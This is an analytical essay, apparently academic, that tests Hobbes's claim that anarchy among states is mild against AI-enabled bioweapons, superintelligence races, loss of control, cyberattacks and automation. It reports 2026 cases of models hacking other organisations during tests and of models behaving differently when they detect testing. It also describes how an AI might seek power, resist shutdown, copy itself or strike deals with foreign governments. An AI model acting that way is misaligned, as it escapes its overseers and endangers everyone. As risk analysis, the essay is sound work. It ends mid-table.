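In Hobbes's state of nature, any individual can kill any other, but states escaped that equality by being large. Nuclear weapons restored it only among the nine states that have them, because a bomb requires uranium or plutonium and an industry to produce the material. Making a contagious disease requires much less equipment, but most groups lack the expertise, which AI might supply.

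Between April and July 2026, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 people who work on American national security for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Of these, 72% ranked misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among the three greatest threats from AI. The researchers found respondents through professional networks, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey. The sample may therefore be more worried than the profession as a whole.

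According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. A company can refuse such requests on its own computers, but it can't control models that others have published for anyone to download, and the best of those are only months behind.

Knowledge isn't the only obstacle to a biological attack. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. An AI adviser might have spotted the sect's mistakes with anthrax, but its members would still have had to do the laboratory work.

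The threat of retaliation is as weak against a group like that as it is against nuclear terrorists. Governments have more reason for restraint, because a plague they released could spread back into their own country. A weak government might still keep one as a threat, as North Korea keeps its nuclear weapons. But the danger to everyone grows with the number of owners. Suppose each owner has a one in 10,000 chance of using its weapon in a given year. The yearly chance that at least one of them does so is about 0.09% with nine owners and about 9.5% with a thousand.

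If such weapons spread, a sovereign could no longer protect people by guarding the border, because an attack might come from a flat in the capital. This would undermine the mildness claim. Rivalry between states would be only part of the cause, but it contributes because a government afraid of falling behind is less willing to restrict its own companies' models. Defences can also improve, through faster vaccine development and earlier detection of outbreaks. Respondents to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wanted AI to help with detection, but warned that it is making misuse easier more quickly than defences can improve.

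### When the winner loses control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing for superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI, and they think the last could be the worst. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy, with itself at the top. But if the AI escaped that state's control, they write, it "might itself become the hierarch", the superior power over every state.

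This could happen without anyone building a hostile machine. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who pointed out that engineers flooding a valley for hydroelectric power don't need to hate ants to drown an anthill. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. The reward also depends on what a system does, not why, so a system that behaves well in training may have some other aim that happens to call for the same behaviour. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more power, so such a system might seek power and resist being switched off.

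An AI trying to escape might spread copies of itself across the internet or talk people into leaving it switched on. Rivalry between states could give it another way. Rendall and colleagues discuss a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that an AI might send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and offer to help them dominate the world. A weak and frightened ruler might accept, whereas if one authority ruled everywhere, the AI would have no foreign government to approach.

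They also describe a version of Hobbes's diffidence between people and machines. People might fear that an AI was about to gain power over them, and the AI might expect them to shut it down. Each could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

Submission would help the defeated much less than it did in Hobbes's wars, because a superintelligence with machines to do its work would not need subjects as his conquerors did. Hobbes thought people could not make covenants with animals because animals don't understand speech. An AI would understand an offer of obedience but might have no use for it. The subjects of the state that built the AI would be in the same position as everyone else.

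Rendall and colleagues think a race makes this outcome more likely, mainly because careless development is faster. A state in a hurry spends less time and money on safety research, keeps its work secret, and finds it harder to cooperate with its rival on safety. They cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at AGI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any one of these projects could cause a catastrophe, the least cautious developer determines how much risk everyone faces.

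Officials might accept such a risk knowingly. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage from *Superintelligence Strategy* about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than risking nuclear war. The passage warns that officials in an AI race could reason the same way and accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

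Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He thought a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to make superintelligence safe, whereas countries that were nearly level could not. This is a reasonable argument for having a lead, but it works only if the leader later slows down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, since the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

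### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion without saying how likely a loss of control is. They accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, and then argue that these same assumptions make racing a mistake:

1. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and if states understand this and act to protect themselves.
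2. Rivals who understand it have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
3. An AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat the state that built it, so losing control of it would be catastrophic.
4. To give one state such an advantage, AI would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave very little time to learn how to control it.
5. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, and could end liberal democracy.
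6. States would therefore be better off if they all held back, and each should hold back as long as it expects the others to.

Step 3 is the strongest, because it follows almost directly from step 1. A superintelligence able to overpower China's armed forces would not be easy for the Pentagon to contain if something went wrong. Step 4 is plausible but less certain, because AI that sped up all research might also speed up research on control. A state in a race would still be tempted to spend the extra effort on getting ahead.

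Step 5 would have worried Hobbes less than it worries most Americans, since he wanted the sovereign's power to be undivided. But he trusted monarchs because they needed their subjects, and a government with a superintelligence might not need them.

Much depends on step 6. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma and illustrate it with scores. Each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A state does better by matching its rival's choice, and the gain is much larger when the rival holds back. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough.

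But that result depends on how bad it is for a state to be the only one that holds back. They themselves assume that this state ends up at the mercy of its enemy, which they describe as a worst case. If we score that outcome −50 instead of 0, a state needs to be about 86% sure that its rival will hold back too. States may well be in a trust dilemma, but one that could require a great deal of trust.

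Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a state would build superintelligence anyway. In it, the United States thinks its project has a 10% chance of ending in a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If the United States considers domination and extinction equally bad, it will take the 10% risk.

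Hobbes's distinction between the fate of a state and the fate of its people affects whether going ahead seems worth the risk. Suppose that China, like America, would lose control in one case out of ten. Going ahead is then the better choice only if domination is at least 44% as bad as extinction. A president might think it is, but most of the president's subjects probably wouldn't, since they would still be alive under foreign domination. The physicist Arthur Compton made a similar judgment when he recalled the wartime worry that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

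### How likely is a loss of control?

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its models hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models broke into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. ABC News notes that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Still, the models went beyond what their makers had asked for and acted against real targets. Rendall and colleagues add that leading models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they can.

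That fell some way short of a permanent loss of control, because the companies noticed and were able to stop the models. But several researchers think worse could follow soon. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

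Many of them worry about the combination of faulty aims and self-improvement. Fortune (2026) describes this as a central concern of the AI company employees who asked the American government in July to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research. If AI designs its own successors, a fault in one generation could pass to the next before anybody notices, and each generation might arrive sooner than the last.

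Sceptics have several replies. Some respondents to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues thought current AI far too unreliable to be so dangerous, and others argued that people can manage a system that has no will of its own. The journalist Carl Franzen, who also reports Hubinger's estimate, wrote in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (September 2026) that he was less worried about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill each other. Fearon's point about weapons also applies to a rogue AI, since even a brilliant plan is useless until somebody builds and operates the machines it requires.

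Unreliability is a weak reason for comfort, because AI is improving quickly and an unreliable system can also do harm. The remark about will is not much better because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, developers train AI to pursue complicated strategies, and it can do so whether or not it is conscious. The argument about machines is stronger. To do without people, an AI would need robots, power stations and chip factories that could run without them, and nobody has built those yet. It could do enormous damage before then, but in doing so it would probably destroy what it depended on.

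Surveys don't settle the question. In a 2023 survey, half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the danger for granted. A University College London poll of more than 4,200 researchers found more optimism, with 54% saying that AI has more benefits than risks and only 9% saying the reverse. But the researchers were polled in the summer of 2024, before models that reason at length were available, as Tech Brew (2025) points out. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half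 of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI.

These surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't show how much opinion has changed. Respondents may not even have the same technology in mind. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that AI experts fall roughly into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent people might not be able to control. Only about a fifth of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any aim gives an AI a reason to seek power.

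The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that AI sometimes exceeds its instructions. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, and the figures of 5 or 10% are informed guesses. Assuming that the true figure is close to zero would be as rash as assuming that it is 10%.

### When fear favours a pause

Hobbes thought danger could lead people to make peace as well as to fight. Near the end of chapter 13 he puts fear of death first among the passions that "incline men to peace". Defenders of nuclear deterrence think the same passion has kept the great powers from fighting each other. If a race to superintelligence might kill everyone, perhaps fear will stop states from racing.

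Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a simple model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to work out how much fear that would take. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything and the loser scores 0. If the winner's AI escapes control, both states score −*C*. A state that pauses is slower, but its own AI carries no risk of escape. If a racing state wins, its AI has a 15% chance of escaping, a figure they base loosely on surveys of researchers.

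If *p* is a state's chance of winning, *s* the chance that its own AI would be safe and *r* the chance that its rival's would be, its average score is

*p* × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *p*) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

In one of their cases, the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and a small lead matters a good deal. Racing against a rival that has paused then raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. The table shows the state's average score for three values of *C*.

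| What the state does | What its rival does | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, each state does better to race whatever its rival does, so both race, even though both would do better if neither did. When *C* is 5, each state does best by copying the other, which is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. When *C* is 10, each does better to pause even if the other races. For evenly matched states, a joint pause becomes stable once *C* reaches about 1.6, and pausing alone becomes worthwhile at about 8.9.

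If one state is well ahead, the two states can have opposite incentives. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused, and *C* is 2. The leader then does best to pause, because it will probably win without running the risk. The other state does best to race, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion, and it is a worrying result for anyone who expects the leader's caution to set an example.

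In the model, racing isn't always in a state's interest, but states may still race. *C* measures how much worse extinction is than defeat, in units of the difference between defeat and victory. A ruler who considers defeat as bad as extinction therefore has a *C* of zero and will race. For many subjects *C* would be very high, because they would lose far more by dying than by living under a foreign government. So fear of extinction is likely to restrain a government only if that government gives much weight to what its subjects stand to lose.

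In the model, a state that "pauses" still has an even chance of building superintelligence and winning safely, so pausing amounts to slow development with perfect safety. A real moratorium would have no winner while it lasted, and nobody knows whether slower work would remove the danger. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the race as a single choice by two states and assume everybody agrees on *C*.

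They believe governments' fear is growing, and cite the researchers' warnings of 2023, Britain's safety summit that year, and the safety institutes that several countries then set up. Most of that evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and the American government has since put more emphasis on winning. Voters may be more cautious. In September 2026 Common Dreams reported a poll in which more than two-thirds of American voters supported a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until safeguards were in place and to ban superintelligence.

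### Why this fear may restrain states less

Governments deciding how to live with nuclear weapons had photographs of Hiroshima, and later watched hundreds of test explosions. They have no such evidence about superintelligence, which doesn't exist, and the people who know most about AI disagree about the danger. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the chance that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75%. Disagreement between governments would be enough to ruin a pause. In the table, if one state puts *C* at 5 and the other puts it at 1, the less worried state races whatever the other does, and the more worried state knows this and races too.

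The danger comes from a state's own project as well as its rival's. A government can avoid nuclear retaliation by not attacking, but stopping its own superintelligence project won't protect it from an accident at someone else's. Fear can even become a reason to race. Suppose each of two governments thinks its own project has a 5% chance of killing everyone and its rival's has a 20% chance. If each expects the other to go ahead, each will conclude that winning the race makes extinction less likely. They can't both be right, but Hobbes would have expected both to believe their own project was safer. He remarks in chapter 13 that people will admit that many others are wittier or more learned, but hardly believe that many are as wise as themselves.

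No safe test can settle the matter either. A bomb exploding in a desert shows what it would do to a city, but a superintelligence that behaves well in a laboratory may be doing so because it has worked out that it is being tested. Optimists can blame a weaker AI's misbehaviour on somebody switching off the guardrails, and take good behaviour as evidence that the problem is solved. Rendall and colleagues worry about this kind of complacency, and compare it to the way decades without nuclear war have led people to behave as if deterrence will never fail.

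Smaller accidents may still frighten governments into acting. After the break-ins of summer 2026, an American congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. The Cuban missile crisis provoked a much stronger reaction. Security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues said that no institution has a procedure for acting on signs that people are losing control of AI. Among those who estimated both the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk they would accept, 61% put the risk at or above their limit, so people can go on living with a risk they consider unacceptable.

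Hobbes wouldn't have found this surprising, since on his account fear leads to peace only when people can see a way to stop together.

### Can a comfortable life under such a risk be mild?

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 1%, the expected number of deaths is 82 million, which is more than most estimates of the Second World War's death toll. The 82 million is an average over a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does.

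The table spreads such a risk over ten years, so that we can compare it with the death rates from earlier wars.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Expected deaths | Average per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 10 |
| 1% | 82 million | 100 |
| 5% | 410 million | 500 |
| 10% | 820 million | 1,000 |

At 1%, the average is a little below 140, Pinker's rate of war deaths for Germany in the twentieth century. At 5%, it is close to his disputed figure of 524 for stateless societies. If Hubinger is right that the chance is above 10%, the average is about as high as the rate of war deaths in the German lands during the Thirty Years' War. The average leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and some philosophers consider their loss far worse than the deaths themselves.

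These averages are only as reliable as the guessed probability of extinction. If that probability is one in 100,000, the expected number of deaths is 82,000, and AI hardly changes the comparison. We also shouldn't attribute all of the risk to rivalry between states, since companies under a world government might build AI they couldn't control. If the probability were 5% with rival states and 2% with a single government, rivalry would account for three percentage points, or about 300 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

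Someone might reply that none of this is misery. As with nuclear war, people who don't expect the catastrophe carry on as usual, and very few people today expect AI to kill them. Judged by industry alone, their condition is mild and will remain so unless the catastrophe comes.

Hobbes objected to the "danger of violent death" in the state of nature as well as to the fear of it. People can live comfortably under rival sovereigns without being safe, just as someone can feel well with an undiagnosed heart condition. If rivalry adds several percentage points to the chance of extinction, Hobbes's claim that anarchy among sovereigns is milder is still true of subjects' daily lives but false of their safety. If rivalry adds only a small fraction of a point, the claim is true of both.

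Most of the people at risk would have no part in the race. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's population. The other four-fifths live under sovereigns who can't protect them from an accident in an American or Chinese data centre, and who would have little say in whether anyone took the risk.

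## Cyberattack, automation and subjects' livelihoods

AI could also make Hobbes's claim false without killing anybody. He thought anarchy among sovereigns was milder because they "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects". That would stop being true if sovereigns could no longer keep foreigners away from what their subjects produce, or if machines did the work and sovereigns lost their reason to protect the people. AI-assisted cyberattacks have begun to test the first possibility, but the second is still mostly a forecast.

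### Attacks behind the frontier

Breaking into a company's computers used to take skill and patience. Attackers can now connect a cheap AI model to software that security testers wrote to probe their clients' systems. The AI tries one weakness after another and learns from each failure. According to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), such attacks quickly link several minor security mistakes until the attacker controls the system.

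Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier its head, Richard Horne, had warned that an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks might be coming (Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne said AI had made it possible to find, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years, but had not created new ways to attack.

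Japan has published more detailed figures. Companies there must report leaks of personal data within days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 303 for September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from about 10 to about 52. Later in October a life insurer, an airline and a university hospital reported possible leaks.

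These are counts of reported breaches, and nobody has shown how many involved AI. One attack on a cloud provider can also lead many of its customers to report breaches. But in Japan's case there is good reason to suspect that AI played a part. *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*, from News On Japan, reports that the language used to make Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers and that AI has removed that obstacle.

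On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, around the world since at least October. The notice calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order requires the term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The term here refers to existing tools, not to AI far more capable than people.

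### States and thieves

Hobbes's claim is about rivalry between sovereigns, so it matters who the attackers are. The British, Japanese and American warnings are good evidence that attacks are increasing, but they mostly don't identify the attackers. Martin reports that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of the new tools.

In late October hackers took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest theft of the autumn. The American government blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig (2026), *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Binance closed for several days and replaced the stolen coins from its reserves. Investigators said that about $3 billion had been frozen by early November.

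It is unclear how much AI contributed to the Binance theft, partly because the attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went. The thieves moved the money to a new account every 25 seconds, but Greig quotes an analyst who thought this was ordinary automation under human supervision. So although the theft is the clearest case of a state robbing foreigners, it is weak evidence about AI. We can learn little about states from the clearest evidence about AI.

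The line between war and crime was also unclear in Hobbes's day. Kings licensed private ships to rob their enemies' merchants, and in 1631 raiders from Algiers carried off more than a hundred people from the Irish village of Baltimore. Hobbes made his claim twenty years later, so he evidently didn't think a frontier had to stop every robber for it to hold.

International anarchy also makes ordinary crime harder to punish. A Japanese company can call the police about a thief in Osaka, but if the thief is in a country that won't arrest him, no common power can force that country to arrest him.

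### How much harm the attacks do

Hobbes thought people would stop working if they couldn't expect to keep what they made. The attacks of 2026 are far from having that effect. At October's rate, Japanese companies would report about 19,000 breaches a year, or about one for every 185 of Japan's roughly 3.5 million businesses. The real number of attacks would be higher, since Xinhua notes that the figures leave out banks and telecommunications firms. Some large companies had to suspend their online services, as News On Japan reports in *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses*, but hardly anyone would give up a business because of a risk of this size.

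Attacks on hospitals and power supplies are more serious. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one hospital later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within about six hours. Russian missiles and drones have since done far more damage to Ukraine's power stations. Neither cyberattack depended on AI, but they give some idea of what more frequent attacks might do.

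The NCSC had not, however, seen attackers exploit any new weaknesses, and it said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. AI helps defenders too. Horne pointed out that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

That reassurance has limits. The NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody noticed. Present tools are noisy and so easy to detect, but it warns that later ones may not be. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. A clinic with no IT staff may never take precautions that would protect it.

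Soldiers at a border can't stop a hacker abroad from attacking a shop's website, so each business now has to guard itself as well as do its work, much like the man in Hobbes's state of nature. Governments give advice and chase thieves but can't keep them out.

So far this costs little. Gartner, a research company, forecast in 2025 that the world would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026, or roughly 0.2% of world output. Governments spend more than ten times as much on their armed forces. To bring misery in Hobbes's sense, cyberattacks would probably have to interrupt electricity, water or payments across a country for weeks at a time, repeatedly. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief*, 2026), but attacking a power company is much easier than cutting off a whole country's power. A state at war would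 have more reason than a thief to attempt a nationwide power cut.

### Rulers who don't need their subjects' work

North Korea's thefts also show that a ruler can get rich without his subjects, whereas Hobbes argued in chapter 19 of *Leviathan* that a monarch can be rich and secure only if his subjects are. South Korea's central bank puts the North's yearly national income at roughly $30 billion, so the Binance theft was worth about a fifth of it. The half that nobody had frozen was worth about a tenth, though the regime probably won't keep all of that because launderers take a share. American officials say that North Korea uses such money to pay for weapons.

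AI might give other rulers a much larger source of wealth that doesn't depend on their subjects. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their people fairly well mainly because they need them to pay taxes, run the administration and fight wars. This need gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI did most of the work instead, that reason would weaken, even if nobody intended it and every AI did what its owner wanted.

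Suppose workers receive a share *s* of national income and owners of machines and other property receive the rest. If the government taxes income from work at a rate *a* and income from property at a rate *b*, the share of its revenue that comes from work is

*as* / [*as* + *b*(1 − *s*)]

The table uses illustrative rates of 30% for work and 15% for property. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of American income goes to labour, a share that has been stable for over a century.

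| Workers' share of national income | Tax revenue as a share of national income | Share of tax revenue from work |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | 75% |
| 30% | 19.5% | 46% |
| 10% | 16.5% | 18% |

This could happen without workers becoming poorer. If national income grew tenfold while their share of it fell from 60% to 10%, they would earn two-thirds more in total, yet the government would depend on them far less. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet even their basic needs.

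Rulers also need people to enforce their orders. In 1917 soldiers in Petrograd refused to go on shooting at crowds, and the Tsar abdicated within days. A government with automated police and drones wouldn't have to worry about such refusals, and it could use AI to find its opponents before they organised. Hobbes gave subjects no right to rebel, but he expected rebellion to restrain rulers, calling it the natural punishment for "negligent government of princes". In a passage that Evrigenis quotes, he also says "needy men" are inclined "to stirre up trouble and sedition". A ruler who no longer feared sedition would have one less reason to relieve poverty.

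*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) similarly argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. AI that replaces workers would remove the first reason, and AI that replaces soldiers and police could remove much of the second.

Kulveit and colleagues don't cite Hobbes. They take from the historian Charles Tilly the idea that states responded to their need for citizens. Drago and Laine write about a social contract but base their case on research into oil-rich countries rather than on Hobbes. Applying either argument to the mildness claim therefore goes beyond what they wrote, but it is a natural step because both arguments describe the loss of the dependence Hobbes relied on.

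### What rivalry adds

A world government could also replace its workers with machines, so rivalry between states isn't the only possible cause of automation. Kulveit and colleagues think rivalry adds pressure to automate, because a country that insists on human soldiers and officials may fall behind one that doesn't. They cite *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes and colleagues, 2024), which argues that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not people benefit.

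This effect has sometimes favoured ordinary people. In an example Drago and Laine retell from *Anarchy as Architect*, a few warriors in chariots could dominate the battlefield when weapons were made of scarce bronze. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Kant, too, thought rivalry won people some freedom, since armies depended on their work. If AI weapons mattered more to military strength than people did, the same rivalry would give rulers a reason to spend on data centres instead of their subjects.

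*Technological Change and the International System* offers some evidence of this pressure. It finds that over the past two hundred years, countries have adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. If the same holds for AI, the rough parity that discourages states from attacking each other may also speed up the automation that makes their subjects less necessary.

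But a country that supports its people might not fall far behind a rival that doesn't. Suppose AI made both countries ten times richer, with equal output. Giving everyone today's average income would take a tenth of the first country's output, so a rival that gave its people nothing would have only about 11% more to spend on weapons. That difference would hardly matter between countries with nuclear weapons. If output only doubled, the same income would take half of it, and the rival would have twice as much left to spend. So the pressure to neglect people is strongest when machines replace workers without making the country much richer.

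War could also affect people differently if states no longer needed their work. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one participant imagined states fighting with increasingly dangerous AI while "feeling little need to care for collateral damage to humans". That is plausible, but total war exposed people to bombing largely because their work supplied the armies. An enemy would have less reason to bomb a city whose inhabitants contributed nothing to the war, and more reason to bomb data centres and power stations, though the inhabitants would still need the electricity.

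### What oil states show

Rulers of countries that live on oil come closest today to not needing productive subjects. Their money comes from wells that a small workforce can run, so they need little tax and gain little by educating people. Political scientists call these countries rentier states because they live on rents, meaning income from owning something valuable. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect more strongly, because unlike oil it won't run out, and it can also replace officials and soldiers.

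Equatorial Guinea fits the theory well. Oil raised its national income, but the president's circle kept most of the money. In 2010, 109 of every thousand children born there still died young, down from 263 in 1971. Oman was also an autocracy with about as much resource income per person, but its figure fell from 159 to 9 over the same period. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that oil-rich rulers pay for welfare when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in the south when he took power in 1970.

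Norway doesn't fit this pattern at all. It saves its oil money in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per person and is one of the world's best-governed countries. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. This suggests that good institutions, which many countries lack, can survive when a government stops depending on its people's work.

Scholars also disagree about whether oil generally makes governments worse. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own earlier histories and found no sign that oil had made them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil had this effect only after governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s. If they are right, it matters a lot whether AI profits go directly to the state or to many private owners.

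Qatar is a difficult case for Hobbes as well as for Drago and Laine. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work. The state needs their labour far more than its citizens' labour. Yet it spends lavishly on its citizens, while most foreigners can't vote or settle permanently. This suggests that political standing protects people more than usefulness does, at least when the government can easily replace each worker.

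Oil is also a poor substitute for subjects in war. In August 1990, Iraq took about two days to overrun Kuwait, which had plenty of oil but few soldiers. Kuwait needed a large foreign coalition to regain its independence. AI would be more dangerous than oil if it could defend a ruler as well as fund him.

### What might still protect people

People can have political power as voters even if they aren't productive. Rich countries spend around 8% of national income on public pensions, mostly for people who have stopped working. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue but matter less if AI drafted the laws and ran the administration, and if governments no longer feared strikes or protests. Pensioners also paid taxes when they worked, and their children still do. Even so, pensions are strong evidence against the idea that states provide only for people who bring them a return.

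Law could protect people by giving them a right to an income or a share in the companies. But as Kulveit and colleagues point out, payments from the state would make people dependent on it just when it no longer depended on them. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that people who can't support themselves by their labour should not be left to private charity, and that the laws should provide for them as far as "the necessities of nature" require. That is a low standard, and no subject could enforce it.

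Owners of AI companies might want prosperous customers, since consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. Drago and Laine reply that companies could trade with each other, with governments and with a few very rich people. This is possible, at least for a time, since factories stayed busy during the Second World War although people had little to buy. Many ordinary people also own shares through their pensions, so they would receive some of the profits.

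Finally, people may find new kinds of work, as they did after earlier machines replaced weavers and washerwomen. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could eventually do the new jobs too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption looks reasonable in late 2026 for work on a computer, but it is much less certain for nursing, plumbing or infantry fighting. Some customers will also prefer a human teacher or barber even if a machine is cheaper.

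### Jobs, productivity and taxes so far

In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman judged that any gains in American productivity from AI were still small and open to dispute. If AI had replaced most workers, output per worker would have risen enormously, so nothing close to that has happened yet.

Evidence about AI's effect on jobs is mixed. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on Danish workers' pay or hours. The two results are compatible, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Both studies predate AI that can finish software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, so they may be a poor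 guide to the next few years.

Armies also still need people. By 2025, drones were causing most casualties in Ukraine, according to many estimates, yet both sides were short of soldiers. Ukraine had lowered its conscription age, and Russia had brought in thousands of North Korean troops.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. They report that company taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue. In the United States, taxes on personal incomes and payrolls brought in about 84% of federal revenue in 2024. Most of that came from working people, though some was tax on investments.

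## Deterrence, agreement or a world sovereign, 2019 to 2026

Hobbes let sovereigns do without a common power because their subjects could already work in reasonable safety. If AI took that safety away, the same reasoning would seem to call for a power above states, or at least one strong enough to control AI. Kavka set out a similar argument about nuclear weapons. The version for AI needs four premises:

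1. States can do without a common power only while their subjects escape the misery of life without government.
2. Advanced AI will bring subjects that misery, or something as bad.
3. Nothing short of a common power over AI can prevent this.
4. A common power would protect people better than rival states do.

The first premise follows from Hobbes's account of why anyone submits to a sovereign. But a state can lose one of the five conditions and find a substitute, as the nuclear powers did when the threat of retaliation made rough parity less important. So losing one condition doesn't prove that subjects need a common power. The table uses the conditions to test the second and fourth premises.

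| Condition | Rival states in late 2026 | One authority in control of AI |
|---|---|---|
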